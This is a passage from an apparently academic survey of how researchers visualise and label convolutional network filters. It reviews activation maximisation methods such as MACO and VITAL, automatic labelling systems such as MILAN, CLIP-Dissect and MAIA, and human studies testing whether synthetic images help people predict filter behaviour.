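If a researcher runs the ascent on a deep filter with only a limit on contrast, the result usually looks like static. The filter responds strongly to this image, which is full of rapid changes from pixel to pixel, called high-frequency patterns. Olah and colleagues found that a long enough run also brings out some of what the filter detects in real images, but the noise dominates, and carefully tuning the step size did not help.

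"Feature Visualization" says the cause of these high-frequency patterns is not fully understood, but suggests that part of it lies in layers that skip positions. A filter three pixels wide that moves two pixels at a time covers every second pixel twice and the others once. The gradient therefore tends to alternate between strong and weak, and each step adds a faint checkerboard to the image. Pooling has a similar effect, because the gradient passes back only through the largest number in each block.

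The noise also resembles the tiny changes made to an image in an adversarial attack. Fel and colleagues note that networks trained to resist such attacks produce less of it. The noise therefore shows that an ordinary filter responds to patterns that photographs rarely contain, but it reveals little about what the filter does with photographs.

### Penalties, shifts and waves

The first remedies penalised roughness, for example by adding up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels. The row 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 then gets a penalty of 5, and the row 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 gets a penalty of only 1. Other researchers blurred the image at every step, which has much the same effect. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) combined several new penalties and obtained more recognisable pictures. These penalties suppress real edges along with the noise.

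These penalties can also add features to the picture that the filter doesn't respond to. Suppose a filter covers a row of three pixels with the weights 2, −2 and 0, so the third pixel has no effect on it. If we maximise its activation minus half the squared length of the input, the best input is 2, −2, 0. If we also subtract half the squared differences between neighbours, the best input becomes 0.75, −0.5, −0.25. The third pixel is now darker than average only because the new penalty pulls it towards the pixel beside it. A viewer would wrongly conclude that the filter responds to darkness there.

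Another remedy is to shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly at random before each step, which favours patterns that tolerate such changes. A checkerboard that fits the network's grid loses its effect when it moves by one pixel, but a fur texture or an eye still activates the filter. Olah and colleagues shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, scaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels, at each of 2,560 steps. If a filter responds only to lines at one exact angle, the resulting picture may make it look less selective than it is.

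Any image is a sum of waves, from broad shifts in brightness to fine ripples, and the Fourier transform gives the strength and offset of each wave. Olah and colleagues also adjusted these quantities instead of the pixels, scaling them so that broad waves change more with each step. If the scale factor is 10 for a broad wave and 1 for a fine one, and the activation is equally sensitive to both, the broad wave grows 100 times as fast under plain gradient ascent, because the factor applies once in the gradient and again in the resulting image. The best possible image is the same, but the ascent takes a different route and may end at a different local optimum. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether the method only speeds up the search or also steers it towards smoother images.

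The filter does not determine any of these settings. In an undated essay also called *Feature Visualization*, the research project Explainable Intelligent Systems observes that researchers adjust the procedure based on their own judgement of the pictures, rather than committing to one in advance. They may have chosen the settings because they tend to produce clear pictures, so a clear picture is weaker evidence that the filter has a clear meaning.

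### Constraints taken from photographs

According to Fel and colleagues, this recipe fails on modern networks however many random changes the researcher adds. The pictures they made for the 1,000 ImageNet classes with a vision transformer had far more high-frequency content than real photographs. They did not see this in older networks such as VGG. Zhu and Cangelosi are more optimistic, and report recognisable spots for ladybirds and orange-and-black wings for monarch butterflies after using waves and random shifts on a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. But they showed only a few classes and judged the pictures themselves.

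One solution is to use an image generator, a second network trained to turn a short list of numbers into a realistic picture. The ascent then adjusts those numbers instead of the pixels, so it can reach only pictures the generator can produce. This gives the most lifelike results, but nobody can tell which parts of a picture come from the filter and which from the generator. If a filter responds only to eyes and the generator has learned to produce eyes only in faces, the picture will show a face.

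Fel and colleagues designed MACO to make realistic pictures without a generator. It keeps every wave at the strength it has in an average ImageNet photograph, and the ascent changes only the offsets, which determine where the waves line up to form edges and shapes. They chose this split because experiments on human vision suggest that people recognise objects more by the offsets than by the strengths. The method needs no penalty, and the only random changes it needs are cropping and added noise.

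Fixing the strengths prevents an excess of fine ripples, but it also gives every filter's picture the same mixture of broad and fine waves. The ideal picture for a filter that detects thin, regular stripes would have nearly all its strength in a few waves. MACO has to include all the others at their usual strength, which clutters the image. Fel and colleagues partly deal with this by making regions transparent where the gradient stayed small throughout the ascent. Their numerical comparisons with other methods cover only class scores, so they provide no evidence about filters inside the network.

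### VITAL and its study of 58 people

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) replaces maximisation with a matching method, which adjusts a random image until the activations it causes in several layers resemble those caused by about 50 reference images. For a class, the reference images are random photographs of that class. For a filter, they are the small image patches that activate it most.

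VITAL compares two sets of activations by sorting both and matching them by rank. Suppose a filter has activations of 2, 4 and 8 at three positions of a reference image. A synthetic image with activations of 1, 5 and 9 is off by 1 at each rank, so its average squared error is 1. An image that repeats the pattern that most activates the filter might give 7, 8 and 9, with an average squared error of 14. Penalising this larger error discourages the repetition common in earlier pictures. For filters inside the network, VITAL also weights each activation by its estimated influence on the target filter, so that grass behind an animal doesn't appear just because it was in all the reference images.

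Görgün and colleagues made pictures of ImageNet classes and tested whether the network used to make them could recognise them. They ran the same test with CLIP, a separate network trained to match images with text.

| Method | ResNet-50 pictures: recognised by ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 pictures: recognised by CLIP | Transformer pictures: recognised by the transformer | Transformer pictures: recognised by CLIP |
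|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier | 21.3% | 6.7% | 17.0% | 10.3% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% | 24.9% | 17.5% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% | 89.6% | 56.0% |
| Real photographs | – | 69.1% | – | 65.8% |

A picture made to raise one class score often gets a different label, because raising that score doesn't keep the other scores low. ResNet-50, for example, classified a MACO picture of a Maltese dog as a silky terrier, with coral reef in second place.

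VITAL's pictures are much easier to recognise, but they depend heavily on the reference images. In the standard version for classes, the objective does not include the class score, so the class affects the result only through the choice of photographs. When Görgün and colleagues added 20 photographs from other classes to the reference set, CLIP's accuracy fell from 66.6% to 47.3%, although the network had not changed. When they weighted the activations by influence for the mushroom class "agaric", the picture showed mainly the cap and the colour of the spores. Without the weighting, it showed the whole mushroom, including parts that seemed to have little influence on the network. They describe this as a trade-off between a picture people can understand and one that is faithful to the network.

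They also tested the pictures on 58 volunteers, in three parts:

- **Matching a word:** participants saw a class name and rated from 1 to 5 how well each picture fitted it.
- **Matching images:** participants saw image patches that excite a filter and rated how well synthetic pictures of that filter matched them.
- **Free description:** participants described a class picture in their own words, and a language model measured how close the description was to the class name.

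VITAL did best in all three. In the free descriptions, its median similarity score was more than 0.2 above those of MACO and an older method, DeepInversion, on a scale where 1 means identical. This is the most convincing part because there were no hints about the answer, but it had only nine questions, all about classes.

The only part of the study about filters favours VITAL by design. Pictures get higher ratings there for resembling the patches that excite the filter most, and VITAL builds its pictures to resemble such patches. A high rating shows that VITAL achieved this resemblance, but not that the picture isolates what the filter detects. About 72% of the participants who gave their age were between 25 and 34, and the first two parts had only ten questions each.

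A second study asked 42 participants to predict how changes to an image would affect a unit. For nine randomly chosen filters, they were right 95.2% of the time with VITAL, 88.9% with MACO and 87.3% with the Fourier method. These percentages are consistent with 126 answers per method, which would put VITAL eight correct answers ahead of MACO. The study did not compare the methods with natural images, although earlier research, cited in *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025), found that synthetic images had little advantage over natural ones.

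Görgün and colleagues also measured how strongly the pictures excite 90 filters in ResNet-50. At least with the settings they used, the MACO and Fourier pictures excited the filters less on average than the 50 photographs that excite each filter most, even though the pictures were meant to maximise activation. VITAL's pictures excited them slightly more than the photographs did. Görgün and colleagues acknowledge failures of their own method too, such as confused pictures of ambulances and vacuum cleaners, and low confidence among participants who judged its pictures of filters.

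### Sampling many images instead of finding one

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, show that every penalty amounts to an assumption about what images are like. Maximising the activation minus the weighted penalty, a(x) − λR(x), gives the same result as finding the most probable image when probability is proportional to exp(a(x) − λR(x)). The assumptions that penalties make about natural images are usually crude.

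They also object to looking for a single best image, because the most probable image can be very unlike a typical one. If every pixel value varies independently around grey according to a bell curve, the most probable image is plain grey, but with 150,000 pixel values, practically every image drawn at random is full of static.

Zhou and colleagues instead look for a whole distribution of images, one that reaches a chosen average activation while staying as close as possible to the distribution of natural images. If p(x) is the probability of a natural image, the solution is

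q(x) ∝ p(x) × exp(βa(x))

where β sets how strongly the activation counts. Suppose 90% of images have no bars and give a filter an activation of 0, 9% have a few bars and give 1, and 1% show a cage and give 3. With β = 1, the shares become 67%, 18% and 15%. With β = 3, cages make up 97%. A low β thus shows the filter's weaker responses as well as its strongest.

The method draws such images with a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps. At each step, the method also shifts the picture in the direction that raises the activation. It was tested on 100 features of DINOv3, a recent vision model, but not on the model's individual filters. A second network had extracted these features, each of which is a combination of many units.

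Four people and two language models then rated sets of four pictures without knowing which method had produced them. The people gave the new method an average of 2.92 and MACO 1.92 on a scale from 1 to 4 for how clear the shared meaning was, although the pictures from the two methods had similar activations. The raters did not have to predict how a feature would respond to new images, so the scores measure how clear a meaning seems, not whether it is correct.

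The diffusion model is a learned image generator, so it is still hard to tell what it contributes to a picture and what the network contributes. Zhou and colleagues concede that it may favour natural-looking pictures and miss unnatural patterns that matter to the network. The method is also slower than gradient ascent on a single image and needs more memory. They did not compare the method with VITAL in their experiments, so it is unclear which gives better pictures.

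## How images are turned into a proposed meaning

To propose a meaning for a synthetic image, researchers usually compare it with real photographs that activate the same filter and write a few words that seem to fit both.

### From a ranking to a label

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Run a set of photographs through the network and record the filter's activation for each.
2. Sort the photographs by activation and take the top few, and sometimes the bottom few.
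3. Crop or mask each one so that only the region that excited the filter stays visible.
4. Put the filter's synthetic image beside them.
5. Write down what the pictures have in common.

The bottom photographs help narrow down the label. If the top five are all bright, outdoors and in focus, any of these properties could be the cause. If the bottom five are outdoors and in focus but dark, brightness is the best remaining candidate.

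Step 3 relies on the filter's feature map. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), which introduced an automatic labelling system called MILAN, uses the 15 photographs that activate a unit most and marks only the regions where its activation exceeds its 99th percentile. In a photograph of a dog on a lawn beside a car, this can leave only the lawn. But the mask can also hide part of what activates the filter. One unit in the same paper is active on grass only when animals are nearby, so a reader who sees only the marked patches may label it "grass" and wrongly expect it to respond to most lawns.

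### What photographs and synthetic images correct in each other

Photographs often include things that merely tend to appear together. All nine hamster photographs in the earlier invented example included cages, so we can't tell from them whether the filter detects fur or bars. Activation maximisation changes the pixels that affect the filter, so if the filter detects bars, a good synthetic image would show bars and no hamster. Similarly, an arm in a synthetic image suggests that the filter responds to arms, whereas an arm in a photograph of a dumbbell may be there only because people hold dumbbells.

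Synthetic images, by contrast, can be ambiguous. A tangle of fine curved lines could stand for fur, grass or feathers, or for nothing that occurs in the dataset. The photographs show which of these activates the filter.

A mismatch between the photographs and the synthetic image is worth investigating. If the photographs show two unrelated subjects and the synthetic image shows only one, the ascent may have found one of several peaks. If the synthetic image contains a pattern that none of the photographs show, the pattern may come from the penalties, or the dataset may lack it. Agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both kinds of picture are selected or generated to activate the filter strongly.

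### The published readings of critical filters

Ghorbani and Zou followed this procedure for the filters with high Shapley values. For overall accuracy, they took the top filter in each of seven layers of Inception-v3 and showed the five photographs with the most positive activations and the five with the most negative. They also showed synthetic images, which they call Deep Dream images, although each targets a single filter rather than a whole layer. For individual classes, they showed two critical filters per class, with five photographs and a synthetic image for each filter. They also interpreted the top filter in each layer of their gender classifier.

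| What the filters are critical for | Proposed meanings |
|---|---|
| Overall accuracy, earlier layers | white against black; vertical stripes against smooth surfaces |
| Overall accuracy, later layers | how colourful the image is; how crowded it is |
| Recognising zebras | diagonal stripes |
| Recognising dumbbells | dumbbell-like shapes; people with visible arms |
| Telling gender from faces | background colour, skin colour, face angle, amount of hair |

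These readings are plausible, and some would matter if they were right. For example, if a network classifies gender partly by background colour, it has learned something its designers presumably didn't want.

The evidence for these readings is thin, though. Ghorbani and Zou wrote the labels themselves, and they don't report whether anyone else would have chosen the same words. They also didn't test any of the labels on held-out images. The main figure shows seven of the top 100 filters, one per selected layer, and an appendix shows more, but the paper has no matching pictures for randomly chosen filters. Without that comparison, the readings can't show that critical filters are any easier to interpret than the rest. The paper is mainly about finding the critical filters, however, and Ghorbani and Zou claim only that these filters "can have meaningful interpretations".

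A paired label such as "white against black" may also overstate what a filter passes on, even if it describes the filter's full range correctly. If "black" gives −8 and "grey" gives −1, ReLU turns both into zero, so the difference between them is lost.

### Rival labels for the same pictures

"Crowdedness" is a property of a whole photograph, but a filter works on one region at a time. If the ranking uses the average activation over all positions, a filter that detects small, sharp details will put crowded photographs at the top, because they have such details everywhere. A filter that responds to people might do the same. Photographs of busy streets and empty skies fit all three labels, but other images would separate them:

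| New image | "Many objects" predicts | "Fine detail" predicts | "People" predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dozen plain balloons against a clear sky | high | low | low |
| A close-up of rough tree bark | low | high | low |
| One person in plain clothes against a white wall | low | low | high |

The zebra filter's proposed meaning, "diagonal stripes", also has alternatives, such as "stripes at any angle" and "zebra coat". A researcher could draw black and white stripes and rotate them in steps of 15 degrees. If the filter detects diagonal stripes, its activation should peak near one or both diagonals and drop for vertical and horizontal stripes. If it detects stripes at any angle, its activation should hardly change. The researcher could then test "zebra coat" with an image of a deckchair with diagonal blue and yellow stripes, which should produce a low activation if the filter detects zebra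 coat.

Each of these tests needs only a few images and one run of the network per image, which is much less computation than calculating the Shapley values used to select the filters.

### Programs that write the label

People can't label thousands of filters by hand, so researchers have automated step 5. To build MILAN, its developers asked people to describe what the marked regions had in common for about 20,000 units in seven networks, with three people per unit. They then trained one model to estimate how likely a person is to give a description d for a set of regions E, and another to estimate how likely d is for any unit at all. MILAN picks the description with the highest value of

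log p(d | E) − 0.2 × log p(d)

The second term favours specific descriptions. Suppose "animals" has a probability of 0.10 for these regions and 0.05 for units in general, while "dog faces" has probabilities of 0.08 and 0.001. An ordinary captioning model would choose "animals". The formula gives "animals" a score of −1.70 and "dog faces" a higher score of −1.14, so "dog faces" is chosen instead.

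MILAN's descriptions agreed with human ones more closely than the labels from Network Dissection, an older method that matches units to a fixed list of concepts. But MILAN also made mistakes. It labelled one unit "noodle dishes", although a person had described the unit as responding to yellow and green animals, food, instruments and objects. For another unit, the marked regions showed the crowd at a sports event, but MILAN's label was "athletes", so masking doesn't always keep the context out of the label.

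CLIP-Dissect (Oikarinen and Weng, 2023) needs no human descriptions. It uses CLIP to rate how well each word on a long list fits each photograph, and chooses the word whose ratings best match the unit's activations. In MAIA (2024), a language model looks at the top photographs, forms a hypothesis, generates or edits images to test it, and only then writes a label. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports that labelling 100 units with MAIA cost about $65 for a ResNet-50 and $116 for a vision transformer. On the first attempt, MAIA produced no description for between a tenth and a fifth of the units.

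Newer systems still start from the top-ranked images. *AnyBottle* (2026) prints the prompts for an open version of MAIA. The language model receives the four highest activations and a written summary of the four images, because the images don't fit in the prompt. After 25 rounds without an answer, a final prompt requires a label, which may join several concepts with "OR". *LINE* (2026) describes another system in which a language model labels units over several rounds. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) aims to test whether adding contrasting images to the prompt improves the labels.

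*Through the LENS* (2026) labels components of a vision-language model from the text snippets and image crops that activate them most strongly. Its prompt instructs the labelling model to summarise whatever pattern it can infer, even if the examples look like noise, so a component with no clear meaning still gets a label. A label alone is therefore not evidence that the component has a clear meaning, and it has to be tested separately.

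### Scoring a label by the activations it predicts

For years, the common test of a label was to show people the photographs that activated a unit most and ask how well the label fitted them. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that this can't show whether the label also fits images that activate the unit weakly, or whether other images that fit the label activate it at all. For example, "animal" would get a perfect score for a filter that responds to dogs, even though photographs of fish and birds may not activate it.

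Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, start from the label instead. They give it to an image generator, run the pictures through the network, and compare the unit's activations with those for ordinary control photographs. Their main score, the AUC, pairs every generated picture with every control and is the share of pairs in which the generated picture has the higher activation. If two generated pictures give 3 and 5 and three controls give 1, 2 and 4, the generated picture has the higher activation in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. A useless label should score about 0.5.

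They checked the method on units in the final layer, whose correct labels are the class names. In four networks, correct labels averaged 0.98 or 0.99, and random labels averaged between 0.44 and 0.49. They then scored labels for 50 randomly selected units in the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50. CLIP-Dissect averaged 0.95, and INVERT, which chooses labels by maximising the AUC itself, averaged 0.96. MILAN averaged 0.44, no better than chance, even though its descriptions had agreed with human ones better than those of earlier methods. That comparison tested whether MILAN described the top pictures as a person would, not whether its descriptions predicted the unit's activations.

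Part of MILAN's low score may come from the image generator. Kopf and colleagues note that MILAN often gives abstract descriptions such as "white areas", which are hard for an image generator to draw. Ghorbani and Zou chose similar words for critical filters, such as "white", "smooth" and "colourful", so this test could give those labels low scores even if they were right. The test can also give a high score to a label that is much too narrow. If a filter responds to all dogs, for example, pictures generated from the label "Dalmatian" will activate it strongly, and the label will score well.

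Oikarinen and colleagues tested for labels that were too broad or too narrow by estimating the correlation between a unit's activation and the presence of the labelled concept across all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Paying three people to check every image would have cost about $600 per label and produced bad data, because the online workers made errors 13% of the time. If 50 of the 50,000 images contained a concept, a worker would find about 43 of them and wrongly mark about 6,500 others. The researchers instead chose 90 images per label, favouring those that an automatic model predicted would be most informative, and corrected for the uneven sampling. They then combined two people's answers with the model's estimate. The whole study cost $720 instead of an estimated $108,000.

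They tested five labelling methods on 100 random units in the last block of a ResNet-50 and 100 in a late layer of a vision transformer. These are the average correlations over both networks:

| Method | How it finds a label | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations, limited to one concept | fits concepts to the full range of activations | 0.195 |
| CLIP-Dissect | matches words to activations through CLIP | 0.160 |
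| MAIA | language model that runs experiments | 0.125 |
| INVERT | class label that the unit separates best | 0.122 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | language model that describes the top images | 0.120 |

A correlation of 0.195 means that even the best method's label accounts for only about 4% of the variation in the unit's activation. Some of the shortfall was unavoidable, because a yes-or-no concept can't match a graded activation exactly and the workers' errors lower the figure. Labels with several concepts do better. In an automatic version of the test on the transformer, the correlation for Linear Explanations rose from 0.297 to 0.349 when it was allowed an average of 1.8 concepts per unit instead of one.

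Oikarinen and Weng developed the two highest-ranked methods, which is a reason for some caution about the ranking, but their explanation of it is convincing. Methods that rely on a few top images tend to produce labels too specific to cover weaker activations, and the more elaborate ones are also less consistent. The human readings of critical filters also rely on the strongest activations. The low scores are a good reason not to trust an untested label, but they don't show that the human readings are wrong, because the tested units were a random sample and programs produced the labels.

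A test on held-out images is no longer hard to automate. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) took the ten images that most activate a sparse autoencoder feature, a combination of units extracted by a second network. They cut the images into patches and had a program caption each patch. A language model wrote a label from five of the images. The same model, or a second one, then used the label to predict the activation for every patch of the other five images and of five random ones. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. They found that this score did not correlate with standard measures of such features, including how rarely they are active and how well they rebuild the original activations. Nothing in the procedure is specific to these features, so it could be adapted to filters.

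*Letting the Neural Code Speak* (Lad, Franke and colleagues, 2026) describes a full loop of this kind for neurons in the visual cortex of monkeys, using computer models fitted to recordings of their activity. For each neuron, the researchers selected the 15 images with the highest predicted activity and the 15 with the lowest from a set of 1.2 million. A language model wrote one hypothesis for each group, and the researchers generated new images from both hypotheses. In the mid-level area V4, the images meant to excite a neuron pushed 96.1% of neurons above the 95th percentile of their responses to natural images, compared with about 10% for random photographs. Images meant to suppress activity worked for 97.6% of neurons in V4 but only 56% in V1, the first visual area of the cortex. Lad and colleagues suggest that language may not describe the simple features in V1 well.

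The same fitted models were used to select the original images and evaluate the new ones, so an error in a model could affect both steps. An artificial network doesn't have this problem, because its activations can be computed exactly. The suppression result is still relevant to the "against black" and "against smooth" halves of Ghorbani and Zou's labels. Even when a label accurately describes what excites a unit, its description of what silences the unit may need a separate test.

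Another way to test labels is to use them to choose which units to remove. MILAN's developers trained a ResNet-18 on photographs from ten classes, with the correct class name printed in the corner of half the photographs. Its accuracy was 58.8% on test images with random class names in the corner, compared with 69.9% without misleading text. The developers examined 1,024 units, and MILAN's descriptions mentioned text, words or letters for 300 of them. Removing 13 of these 300 units raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points, while removing units without regard to their labels raised it by less than 1 point. The developers chose the number 13 using results on misleading images, and without those results the gain was 3.1 points. So MILAN's labels contained useful information here despite their poor score in the *CoSy* test.

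### Whether a label survives a change of photographs

Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare automatic labelling to training a classifier in reverse, because it searches for a human label that matches a unit rather than a network that matches human labels. Both processes can overfit, so a program that picks the best of 20,000 words will sometimes pick one that fits a particular set of photographs only by chance.

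They work out how large this error can be. If the measure of fit is the share of images on which label and unit agree, then with probability at least 1 − δ the measured fit of every label on the list is within

r = √( ln(2|C| / δ) / 2n )

of its true value, where |C| is the number of candidate labels and n the number of photographs. The chosen label can then be at most 2r worse than the best one on the list. With 20,000 words, 50,000 photographs and δ = 5%, r is 0.012. With 1,000 photographs, it is 0.08.

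Simple agreement has the tightest guarantee of the measures they study, but it can give a high score to a meaningless label. If a unit counts as active on its top 5% of images, a label that fits no image agrees with it 95% of the time. The AUC avoids this problem, but its guarantee is looser for rarer concepts. For a concept in one image out of 1,000, the frequency of a single ImageNet class, r rises to 0.37 even with 50,000 photographs. The AUC runs from 0.5 for a useless label to 1 for a perfect one, so a guarantee that loose is almost uninformative.

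Yan and colleagues call a label faithful if its true fit is high. Their motivating example is a chest X-ray network in which a unit labelled "lung opacity" actually responds to markings used by a particular hospital. Their guarantee would not rule out that mistake if the markings and the opacity always appeared together in the images, because both labels would fit equally well. The guarantee covers errors that come from having too few images, and adding more images of the same kind would not help to distinguish two features that always appear together.

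To test how stable the labels were, they resampled the photographs 100 times with replacement, keeping the set at its original size, and reran the labelling method each time. For each unit, they recorded how often the most frequent label came up and how many different labels it took to cover 90% of the runs. ConvNeXt in the table is a convolutional network from 2022.

| Network | CLIP-Dissect: share of runs with the most frequent label | CLIP-Dissect: labels needed to cover 90% of runs | Network Dissection: share of runs with the most frequent label | Network Dissection: labels needed to cover 90% of runs |
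|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 66.9% | 3.11 | 79.2% | 2.08 |
| Vision transformer | 51.2% | 5.93 | 91.3% | 1.34 |
| ConvNeXt | 53.7% | 5.61 | 27.8% | 6.99 |

In the worst case, a unit's most frequent label came up in little more than a quarter of the runs. Some of these changes are harmless, since a switch between near-synonyms counts the same as a switch between unrelated words. But as the number of photographs grew from 100 to 50,000, CLIP-Dissect changed its label for one ResNet-50 unit from "python" to "sculpture", then to "reptiles", then back to "python". Yan and colleagues propose reporting a set of labels instead of one, adding the most frequent labels until they account for 95 of the 100 runs. They prove a lower bound on the probability that this set contains the right label, but only if the right label is among the candidate labels and fits better than every other by some margin.

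The same check would work for labels that people write. A resampled set leaves out any given photograph about 37% of the time, so only about one set in ten would include all five of a filter's top photographs. "Vertical stripes" would probably still fit if one or two of them were missing. "People with visible arms" is less certain, because a few replacements without arms could change the label.

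## What counts as an interpretable filter, and how this is tested

A stable label is one sign that a filter is interpretable, but researchers use "interpretable" for at least three different measurements. Class selectivity is how strongly a filter favours one class. Concept alignment is how closely the regions where the filter is active match a named concept. Human prediction is how well people can tell which new images will excite the filter. A filter can score high on one measure and low on another, so a finding about "interpretable filters" may hold for only one of them.

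### Class selectivity

Class selectivity requires only activations and class labels. Morcos and colleagues, in the 2018 work mentioned earlier, used this formula:

selectivity = (A − B) / (A + B)

A is the filter's average activation on the class that activates it most, and B is its average activation over all the other classes. If activations can't be negative, the result ranges from 0 for a filter that responds equally to every class to 1 for a filter that responds to only one.

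Suppose a filter that detects stripes has an average activation of 2.0 on zebras and 1.2 on everything else, since shirts, fences and deckchairs also have stripes. Its selectivity is only 0.8 / 3.2 = 0.25, although "stripes" describes it perfectly. Another filter averages 2.0 on ski resorts and 0.05 elsewhere, so its selectivity is 0.95, but it could be responding to a mixture of glare, camera angle and background colour that nobody could put into words. Selectivity therefore measures how useful a filter is for picking out one class, and gives little information about whether its behaviour has a simple description.

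### Overlap with a named concept

Concept alignment comes from Network Dissection, the labelling method with a fixed list of concepts. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, treated each filter as if its job were to mark every place in a photograph where some concept appears. They then compared the filter's marks with marks made by people. In the 2020 version, Bau and colleagues used a second network to mark 1,825 concepts automatically. The score is called intersection over union:

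IoU = P(concept present and a > t) / P(concept present or a > t)

Here a is the filter's activation at one position, and the probabilities are taken over all positions in all the images. The activation exceeds the threshold t at only 1% of positions (0.5% in the 2017 version). A score of 1 means that the activation exceeds t at exactly the positions where the concept appears. The filter is labelled with its best-matching concept, and in both versions it counts as a detector only if the score is above 4%.

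That cut-off is low. If a concept and a filter's active region each cover 1% of all positions, the filter reaches 4% when about 8% of its active region lies on the concept, so more than nine tenths of its strongest activity can be elsewhere. The cut-off is still well above chance, because a filter with randomly placed activity would score about 0.5%.

The highest possible score also depends on how common the concept is. If sky covers 30% of all positions, a filter that is active on 1% of positions can score at most 3.3%, even if every one of them is sky. With the 1% threshold, no filter can pass the cut-off for a concept that covers more than a quarter of all positions or less than 0.04% of them. Bau, Zhou and colleagues found that different cut-offs changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

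A good detector can also have a low score. One filter in the VGG-16 trained on scenes matched airplanes with an IoU of only 9.0%. Bau and colleagues then used its highest activation in each photograph to tell ImageNet's two airplane classes from all the others, and it was right 85.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Outlining an airplane is harder than detecting that one is present. A filter that responds only to tails and engines could detect airplanes well but outline them badly.

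The program is also limited to a fixed list of concepts, so a filter that detects something not on the list gets a low score or a wrong name. In an AlexNet trained on scenes, the program labelled one filter "crosswalk", where a person had written "horizontal lines". Bau, Zhou and colleagues also showed people 15 image patches per filter and asked whether the program's label described most of them. For the filters in the last convolutional layer that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of the program's labels and 91% of labels written by people.

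An experiment in the 2017 paper shows that accuracy can't be used to measure how well filters match nameable concepts, because a network doesn't need that match to be accurate. Bau, Zhou and colleagues replaced the outputs of the 256 filters in AlexNet's last convolutional layer with 256 random mixtures, each a weighted sum of all the original outputs. They chose mixtures that the next layer could undo exactly, so the network could give the same answers as before. But the number of distinct concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%, which shows that single filters match nameable concepts far more often than random mixtures do.

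### Human prediction

Most studies of synthetic images use people as judges. Barez and colleagues define the usefulness of an explanation as a difference between two probabilities:

P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it)

Many experiments report only the first probability, which readers then compare with the 50% expected from random guessing. But people can often beat 50% without any explanation, so this comparison can make an explanation look better than it is.

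Three invented filters show how the measures come apart:

| Filter | Class selectivity | Concept alignment | Human prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes on any object | low | high only if the list includes stripes | high |
| Any patch of sky | low | low, because sky covers so much of the dataset | high |
| A nameless mixture of cues found only in photographs of ski resorts | high | low | high if one of two test images is a ski resort, low if both are |

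The last row shows a weakness of human prediction, which is that the result depends on which images the researcher asks about. A person who wrongly believes that the third filter detects snow would pick the ski resort over a kitchen every time and get full marks.

### Choosing between two photographs

Later work followed the design of the GoogLeNet experiment by Borowski and colleagues, in which people scored 82% with synthetic images and 92% with photographs. For each choice between two new photographs, participants saw nine reference images that excite the filter most and nine that excite it least, and after each answer they learned whether it was right. Without reference images, they did little better than chance. They were more confident with reference photographs than with synthetic images, and their correct answers were about 3.7 seconds faster.

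In a second experiment, with 23 people, the gap was wider, at 91% for photographs and 72% for synthetic images. When people saw only one image that excites the filter, accuracy was 73% for a photograph and 64% for a synthetic image. Showing more of these images, or also showing ones that excite the filter least, improved accuracy for both kinds, but more for photographs. People who knew about convolutional networks did no better than people who didn't, which suggests that lack of training isn't what makes synthetic images harder to read.

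Photographs may have had an unfair advantage, because the test images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that researchers mainly want to know how a network behaves on natural images. Photographs seem like the right test images for that question, but using them meant that a synthetic image could not score better by showing a response to something that photographs rarely contain.

Participants disagreed widely about how intuitive the synthetic images were, and a few found them exhausting. Three said the images with the lowest activations were important to their decisions. Borowski and colleagues admit that they were often surprised when participants found the right answer, and didn't know how the participants had done it. A control experiment six years later partly explained this.

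### Predicting the effect of covering part of an image

The best argument for synthetic images is that they separate what makes a filter respond from what merely appears alongside it, such as the bars from the hamsters in the earlier example. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this directly in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021).

Researchers took a photograph that strongly excites a GoogLeNet filter and made two copies, each with a 90-by-90-pixel square covered. They placed one square where it lowered the filter's activation most and the other where it lowered it least. Participants had to choose the copy that still excited the filter more. If synthetic images show what causes a filter to activate, people who have seen them should know which part of the photograph must stay visible.

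Fifty online participants took part in each of five conditions. The two lead researchers also did the whole task to check how well an expert could do.

| Reference images | Online participants | Two researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic images | 67% | 69% |
| Photographs | 67% | 73% |
| Five photographs and four synthetic images | 67% | 68% |
| Photographs blurred except for the most important patch | 66% | 70% |
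| None | 60% | 62% |

By Barez and colleagues' definition, the synthetic images raised people's accuracy by 7 percentage points. Photographs raised it by the same amount, and combining the two gave no further improvement. Zimmermann and colleagues also tested a rule that uses no information about the filter: choose the copy where the main object is more visible. This rule was right 63% of the time. So people could have achieved most of their accuracy in this task by assuming that the filter responds to the main subject of the photograph.

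People who saw the synthetic images also agreed less with one another. Cohen's kappa was 0.14 among people who saw synthetic images and 0.33 among those who saw photographs, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. We would expect people to draw the same conclusion from a picture that clearly showed what activates a filter.

Accuracy varied widely between filters, which the averages don't show. A few filters were easy in almost every condition, such as one that seems to respond to yellow and black together, but people did little better than chance on many others. Accuracy also tended to be higher when the two squares had very different effects on the activation. The squares limit the test, because one large enough to cover a dog's eye may also cover much of its face. The task may have missed the fine distinctions for which synthetic images should be most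 useful. The results still count against the broader claim that looking at these images gives people a good grasp of what causes a filter to respond.

### Nine networks and harder questions

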